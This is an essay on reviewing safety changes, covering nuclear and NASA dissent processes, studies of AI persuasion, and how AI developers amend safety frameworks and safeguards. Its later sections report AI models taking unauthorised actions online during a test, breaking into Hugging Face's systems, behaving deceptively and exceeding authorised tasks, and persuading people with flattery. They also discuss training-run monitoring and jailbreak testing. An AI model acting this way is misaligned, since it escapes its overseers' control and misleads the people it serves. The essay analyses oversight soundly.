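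The nuclear rule already requires an evaluation that a reviewer can follow without its author. Research on AI persuasion gives some indirect support for going further and keeping the advocate away until the reviewer has read the case. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a live conversation with a 200-word message from the same model. The conversation changed people's political opinions 41% more with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Part of the difference may be due to quantity, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include much more material than a short message.

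A reviewer who never speaks to the advocate will misunderstand some things that a short call would clear up. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to send written questions after the first reading and file the answers with the case, so the next reviewer can check them.

### Reviewers with their own budget

NASA's best-known attempt to separate reviewers from the people they review came after the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing the seven people on board. Foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch 17 years earlier.

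The board recommended a technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's version has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, with their own funding and their own route to the head of the agency. They do not have an absolute veto. If a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute goes up a level, and the manager may proceed at risk in the meantime as long as the senior people on both sides know.

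In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because of remaining concerns about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely in July. One safe flight is weak evidence that he was right, but he made the decision knowing who objected and why. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

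Histories like this are the main evidence for separate funding, but we cannot tell from them how the same people would have decided under the old arrangement. The drawbacks are clearer, since NASA has to pay for specialists who do not build anything, and these specialists need regular contact with the programme to stay well informed, which may gradually make them less independent.

### Assigned opposition and real dissent

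Many organisations ask someone to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having a colleague who actually disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high award, and the arguments were the same whether participants were told that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it.

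Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a further experiment, which measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. A real dissenter did better than a devil's advocate whose real opinion matched the role, one whose opinion contradicted it and one whose opinion nobody knew.

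Since the arguments were the same, the difference seems to come from believing that the other person means them. But these were short exercises, and they did not measure whether anyone found a hidden error in a technical document. Assigned opposition may be better at finding such errors. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other. The San Onofre and 737 MAX failures both centred on a bad assumption, so the extra time could be worth it.

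Nemeth suggests a more demanding version of the role. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong. The writer must also answer questions about the memo. The equivalent for a safety review would be a written account of how the change could fail, including at least one calculation that the change's advocate did not supply. Nemeth's example is one firm's practice and not a trial, but such a memo is hard to write without examining the case closely.

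A simpler measure is to collect each reviewer's judgement before the group talks. In the stepladder technique, which Brodbeck and Kugler (2020) also studied, people join a discussion one at a time, and each gives an answer before hearing the group's. Rogelberg, Barnes-Farrell and Lowe tested it in 1992 on a problem with an expert answer for comparison. Stepladder groups beat their own best member 56% of the time, compared with 13% for groups that worked together from the start. A review board could get some of the same benefit if every member wrote down a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence before the meeting. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, NASA asked for objections only after Thiokol had announced its new recommendation.

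### How the NRC handles disagreement

Staff who disagree need a way to say so that does not depend on their manager's goodwill. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* lists four ways to raise a disagreement: informal discussion, an open-door policy, the non-concurrence process and the differing professional opinion programme. Staff can use non-concurrence to object to a document that is still in draft, and a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already taken.

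In a non-concurrence, managers have to summarise the objection in their own words, and the dissenter has to approve the summary. This makes it much harder for managers to answer a weaker objection than the one the person raised. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) recommends the same step for differing professional opinions. A non-concurrence can also keep a dispute visible to senior officials. When NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, for example, their paper recorded that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen their findings.

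In March 2026 the NRC set shorter deadlines for handling disputes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The goal for differing professional opinions had been 135 business days, which the NRC did not always meet. It is now 11 to 21. A new screening tool ranks each dispute by safety significance, and the NRC checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until it is finished.

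### The case for and against faster decisions

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many disputes "are not all that safety significant" and that it makes no sense to spend years on them. Congress had also told the agency to let differing opinions affect its schedule only in proportion to their importance for safety. The former NRC officials and staff whom Lutz and Cole consulted mostly agreed. They valued the process, and one dreaded what would happen without it, but they said some cases dragged on for years. Some people who filed differing opinions only wanted the agency to record their view.

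A faster process can also help the dissenter. Suppose one of the three people who voted for the Davis-Besse order had filed a non-concurrence that day, in late November 2001. A process lasting 59 business days would have ended in late February, after the plant had shut down, while one lasting 15 business days would have ended before Christmas. The NRC would already have accepted the delay, but it could still have reconsidered, because the shutdown was about two months away.

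But people who disagree about safety often disagree about how significant a problem is. Someone who accepts the majority's analysis will rate the objection as minor, and the NRC will then spend less effort on it. Boeing's engineers, for example, did not think an unwanted MCAS activation was dangerous enough to need a second sensor. The screening tool could lead to the same mistake unless the dissenter can challenge the rating.

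Some objections also need new technical work. An independent model of the flow in San Onofre's steam generators was useful because it did not depend on the supplier's, but building and checking such a model could easily take more than 21 business days. Without that work, the dissenter can offer only an argument against an analysis that may have taken months.

The NRC has tried the faster process twice, both times for non-concurrences, and took 7.5 business days on average. This shows that the agency can answer quickly, but not that its answers were good. It has at most ten cases a year, so it could have an outside expert review every one. The rule that staff work only on the dispute is the easiest part of the reform to defend, because it saves time without reducing what anyone reads. The deadlines would be safer if a reviewer could extend them for a calculation that might change the result.

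### The advisory committee's narrower role

The NRC is making a similar choice about outside advice. Its November 2026 rule concentrates the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on novel designs and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America reports that the rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments, so it cannot apply before late January 2027. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also spoke in favour of it.

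There is a good argument for this, because a small panel that reviews routine applications has less time for unfamiliar ones. But someone has to decide what counts as novel, and the MAX showed how much can depend on that decision. Outside reviewers are also useful on subjects that seem ordinary. For example, the committee's July criticism of the draft guidance on safety margins applied to the oldest reactors as much as the newest. The rule still lets the committee take up emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is valuable. The committee's independence will depend partly on whether it can choose these subjects itself.

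### Auditing approvals afterwards

An audit can find mistakes that went unnoticed and show reviewers that someone will read their work, but it cannot stop a bad change from taking effect. A small random sample is a weak check. If a hypothetical company approves 200 changes in a year and five of them should have failed, an auditor who examines 20 at random has only a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. A better audit examines every change that could cause serious harm and a random sample of the rest, including changes that staff screened out.

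The auditor should also examine refusals. If only bad approvals come to light, reviewers will learn that saying no is always safe for them, even when it delays a needed improvement.

### How persuasive AI systems are

An advocate can now have an AI system write the case or answer the reviewer's questions, and the AI may itself be the advocate. The strongest evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about UK policy questions or get them to give to charity. On the policy questions, the AI moved opinion 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Letting debaters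 practise against the AI and study its replies did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

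The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, support the same conclusion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making more claims. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

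Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on policy opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a safety review, because the reviewer may sign the approval the same week.

AI persuasion can shift commercial choices more than political opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after an AI promoted it, compared with 22% in the condition with the least influence and the 20% expected from random choice.

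*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, most of which had a correct answer, unlike opinions and book choices. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could earn one for successfully persuading them. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

| Quiz takers' situation | Correct answers |
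|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| The AI argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| The AI argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

The AI's influence over quiz takers fell by about one point with each question, perhaps because they noticed that some of its advice was bad. A reviewer who sees one large proposal a year doesn't get that practice at spotting bad advice.

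### Whether experts and warned readers resist

Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

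The form of the advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, some with help from GPT-4. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed that choice 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were also 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI. Some of that gain may come from better advice, because the AI was right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps.

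Doctors can also improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases where the AI was often wrong. Those who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. When the recommendation was poor, they often picked a similar but better plan. Still, seeing the recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly what the AI suggested, and this effect was not clearly smaller when the advice was bad.

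Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on 72 management consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers to a business problem by questioning it. Unlike the medical systems above, GPT-4 kept defending its original conclusion, first with more statistics and then with apologies and flattery. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. Safety reviewers should do the same, because an advocate who is asked whether a safety case is sound will mostly give more arguments for it.

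Telling people they are dealing with an AI does very little to reduce its influence on them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels had no significant effect on persuasion among 1,601 Americans. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one, although nearly everyone remembered the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings, even detailed ones, changed what people thought of a flattering AI but not how far they followed its advice.

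Some other measures do reduce persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also reports that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a study of 1,992 people, a general warning reduced persuasion by a modest 1.8 points. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded afterwards. A review file should therefore state who wants the change, what they stand to gain, and whether an AI wrote the text.

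### How far this applies to technical reviewers

The size of these effects is probably different in a safety review. People in the political studies talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, on questions where they had little to lose by changing their minds. A technical reviewer usually knows the subject, has days or weeks, can ask for a test and has to sign the result. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, though only by 1.6 points.

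The medical experiments are closer to a safety review, because the participants were experts and the cases had better and worse answers. But the physicians in the sepsis study typically decided in under two minutes. None of these experiments gave an engineer a full safety case and several weeks to examine it. The experiments also used models that are now old or were built for one purpose. Current systems make fewer mistakes and probably produce more persuasive arguments, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to find.

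The effect of volume seems the most likely to apply. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a claim, 37 claims take more than 12 hours, and an AI can produce another 37 in the time the reviewer takes to check one. A page limit would help but might exclude evidence the reviewer needs. A better rule would make the advocate list the few claims that approval depends on, with a source for each, and let the reviewer ignore the rest until those claims have passed.

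### When the advocate is honest and usually right

Most advocates are not trying to mislead anyone, and a good one is right most of the time. A reviewer who refuses to listen to such a person or AI loses useful advice. The quiz results allow a rough estimate of how much. People averaged 70.2% alone, 82.4% when the AI argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. At those rates, listening to the AI raises the average score if it argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. If it did so nine times out of ten, the average would be about 80%.

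That calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. If the harm from following a bad argument is ten times the benefit from following a good one, p has to be about 92.5% before listening does more good than harm on average. For a change that could destroy a plant, the ratio might be in the thousands, and no record of good advice would be enough by itself. The record may also come from easier cases. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row were a poor guide to the suggestions that followed.

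Training reviewers to be more stubborn does not solve this. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, the trained group was less persuaded in every scenario, even when the AI behaved ethically. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that models changed their judgements in response to claimed authority and repeated pressure, and did not reliably distinguish valid opinions from invented ones. The paper warns against simply making AI harder to persuade, because persuasion can also correct errors.

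A reviewer should respond readily to evidence and resist other pressure. One way to do this is to write down, before hearing from the advocate, which results would justify approval and which would rule it out. If the advocate then produces a result that justifies approval, the reviewer should approve quickly, even after months of opposing the change. If the reviewer changes their mind for some other reason, the file should include the new fact that persuaded them and show how someone else checked it.

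If a change is easy to reverse and a failure would show quickly, a limited trial can settle the argument at little risk. For a change like the Flixborough bypass, the reviewer has to insist on the calculation or strength test first, even though this will sometimes delay an honest advocate who was right.

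## How AI developers change their safety rules and safeguards today

AI developers affect how well they control risk when they revise their safety frameworks or change the safeguards themselves. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Changes to safeguards include retuning a misuse classifier or switching off a filter during a test. Developers publish new versions of their frameworks, usually with reasons, but outsiders may not learn of a change to a safeguard until months later, if at all.

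AI developers don't need a regulator's approval before making either kind of change, much like the owner of a US chemical plant, who can authorise even the largest change alone.

### Who can amend a safety framework

The newest version of Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The table compares its amendment rule with those in the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

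| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No particular person | No particular person |
| Who reviews | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff | Internal safety councils, whose role in amendments is less clear |
| Who approves | The board | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule | Not clearly assigned |
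| What the public sees | The new version by the day it takes effect, with a changelog | The new version and an announcement | The new version and an announcement |

Anthropic's rule is the most specific. The company also publishes copies of most revisions with every change marked. But one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees compliance and receives reports of violations. Staff can report violations to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer must also go to a board member.

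The Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, is the closest thing to an independent reviewer. The board must consult the Trust about an amendment but does not need its agreement, and Anthropic does not have to publish the Trust's advice. The policy also does not require a notice period, so outsiders may first see an amendment on the day it takes effect.

### The security requirement Anthropic changed in May 2025

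Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third level included a security standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote to that standard. Previously, the standard did not require Anthropic to protect against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the third level for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

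Anthropic's changelog gives a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought employees added little to the risk. For AI systems that do AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

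Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. His complaint was mainly about the timing. Anthropic's reasons for the change may be correct, but they don't explain the timing, because they would have been just as correct six months earlier or later.

A reviewer would have wanted to know whether Anthropic already met the old standard on 13 May. If it did, the change could have waited until after the launch. Otherwise, the launch date was probably one reason for the change. The changelog does not show which was the case, and Anthropic describes the amendment on its website as "a minor revision".

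Anthropic had relaxed requirements before, after failing to meet them. When it issued version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed several shortfalls, which its policy page still listed in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. Some of its tests were also not designed to establish the required safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. The new version dropped the sixfold figure because Anthropic thought the science could not support it.

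In both cases the company volunteered the information and gave a plausible reason. It argued that the three-month interval had forced teams to run tests quickly when they should have been improving them. But a company that misses a requirement is badly placed to judge whether the requirement was unreasonable, so an independent reviewer would have been particularly useful.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

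Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

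The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing third-level protections remain commitments, but the stronger security needed to stop a state from stealing model weights is now an industry recommendation.

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
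- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

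In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting high risk but justifying deployment anyway will not get the same reaction. They warn that other companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. If the problem is that companies cannot act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

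Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. The old commitment had always had an escape clause. The first version covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second widened it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought a pause was already unlikely, and preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They also say the old rules gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

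Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said publicly that he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so readers know whose argument to test. No one could identify such an advocate for the Flixborough bypass. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to pause.

The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic changed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for being able to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a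 more demanding one and dropped this requirement. Anthropic had, however, already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which served much of the same purpose.

### What Anthropic added in return

Version 3.0 introduced two documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic intends to reach but doesn't treat as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the company's models, its safeguards and the risk that remains.

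The Roadmap can also change, but Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal just because the company cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals the company has completed or altered. For example, Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The February wording is still there, so readers can compare the result with what the company first promised.

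The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. This works like an approval threshold, although all the approvers belong to Anthropic's own governance. The extra requirement is well placed because managers under commercial pressure will find that argument easy to accept.

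Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic treats this kind of review as an experiment. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust power to request further reviews and to approve the reviewers.

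The first condition has already been difficult to apply. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly the main cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms together, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.1 clarified this definition, and version 3.4 revised it again. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress stays steady.

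Four months later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the revised threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this decision on the models it expected to build. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the review requirement depends on a particular model, so the November decision does not seem to trigger it. The decision does weaken the suspicion that Anthropic revised the threshold in July to avoid meeting it, since a company trying to do that would be unlikely to declare the threshold met so soon.

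Outside review has begun anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section of the August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is still in a weak position. The policy's terms for a full external review are better because they restrict only confidential information.

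Anthropic has since started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. It also stopped releasing new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company announced the pause on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise. He still considers a halt to AI development itself infeasible and undesirable.

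Anthropic paused releases nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause, which shows that a company can stop without a rule that requires it to. But its policy had not changed two days after it announced the pause, so the pause seems to rest on a decision by managers, who could reverse it just as quickly.

### Changing a safeguard in operation

Anthropic's Risk Report is the baseline for safeguards already in use. Once a report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the current ones.

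An outsider might therefore learn of a change up to six months after it took effect. The owner of a US nuclear plant can take up to two years to report a change, but must first evaluate it in writing against fixed criteria. Anthropic's policy has no such criteria, does not require a written evaluation of each change, and lets the company decide which changes are noteworthy.

Anthropic may well have stricter internal procedures. Its *Risk Report* for August 2026 has sections on reviewing models before internal use and on reviewing proposed code changes. Outsiders can more easily see that these steps exist than judge how well they work.

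A failure at Anthropic shows why the baseline has to be complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing for 11 months from platforms on which contractors rate the company's models, and that nobody at Anthropic noticed. The company's first Risk Report, published during that time, did not treat the platforms as a possible source of risk, so checking the safeguards against the report would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It thought real harm very unlikely, partly because most of the conversations were short, but concluded that other problems of the same kind were more likely to exist than it had thought.

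Testing can also change safeguards, because developers sometimes remove one to measure what a model can do without it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the model was intentionally running without its cyber safeguards and had been given internet access. Each decision might be reasonable alone. Under a change-control process, removing the safeguards would count as a temporary change, and someone would have to ask what else needed to be in place while it lasted, as somebody at Flixborough should have asked about the bypass.

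OpenAI had a similar problem with an unreleased model that, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This was in effect a screening error, since OpenAI used its estimate of the model's abilities to decide how closely to watch it.

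OpenAI now requires monitoring of every training run that uses reinforcement learning on models above a set level of capability. The new system samples every token, the small pieces of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI announced the change on 18 August, having applied the system to its Astra model's use of tools since 7 August. If an engineer later proposes sampling fewer tokens to reduce the cost, the company will be able to calculate the saving exactly, but nobody will know which alerts it would miss.

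OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules. In November it began a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could help close the gap between what a developer does and what it publishes, if they can see changes before the changes take effect.

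### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

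These conditions are better than an unlimited right to respond to competition. The public acknowledgement is particularly useful because it would let critics dispute the reasons. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, just after a competitor has released a product. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds. Once a dangerous system is widely available, a developer can argue that another one adds little risk, and each further developer can make the same argument with more justification than the last. NASA came to accept O-ring damage in much the same way, over successive flights.

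Anthropic's current policy also takes competitors into account, mostly as a reason to strengthen its own safeguards. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, as it announced on 18 August 2026. The timing was awkward because the company already had evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company applied the existing threshold and concluded that Astra had met it, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI was right to apply the existing rule to the model that prompted the rewrite before changing that rule.

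### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is the best public example of a release check working. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

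OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, but it postponed the release because the model did not meet the standard in an internal test. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the launch date took priority over the standard.

One refusal is limited evidence about the process behind it. The news reports do not explain who made the decision, whether anyone argued against it, or whether OpenAI set the pass marks before it saw the results. An outsider would need those pass marks to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. Even so, a company whose safety staff have recently stopped a major release will find it easier to stop another.

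### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover changes to safety frameworks. All of them are about disclosure, and none requires a regulator's consent.

| | What the developer must do after a change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Add a version number, date and changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it | A voluntary code, published in July 2025, for showing compliance with the AI Act |
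| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, after amendments that brought the two laws closer together | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53's framework rules apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must follow the framework they publish and review it at least once a year. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore makes secretly departing from a framework riskier than openly weakening it.

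The 30-day rule applies only to a "material" modification, so the developer decides whether each change qualifies. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment would have been a hard case if the law had been in force. The company regarded it as minor, and it altered only one footnote, but it removed a whole class of attackers from a security standard. The number of words changed is a poor guide to a modification's significance, as is the number of lines changed in aircraft software.

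The EU code avoids this gap by requiring a changelog for any update. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that the framework, or their compliance with it, has become seriously inadequate. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy, including material withheld from the public, but only after the developer has adopted the new version.

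Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It could therefore amend the better-known scaling policy without necessarily changing the document the law applies to. But Anthropic's own rule on timing is stricter than California's, because it requires the company to publish each new version of the scaling policy by the day that version takes effect.

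### Which steps are missing

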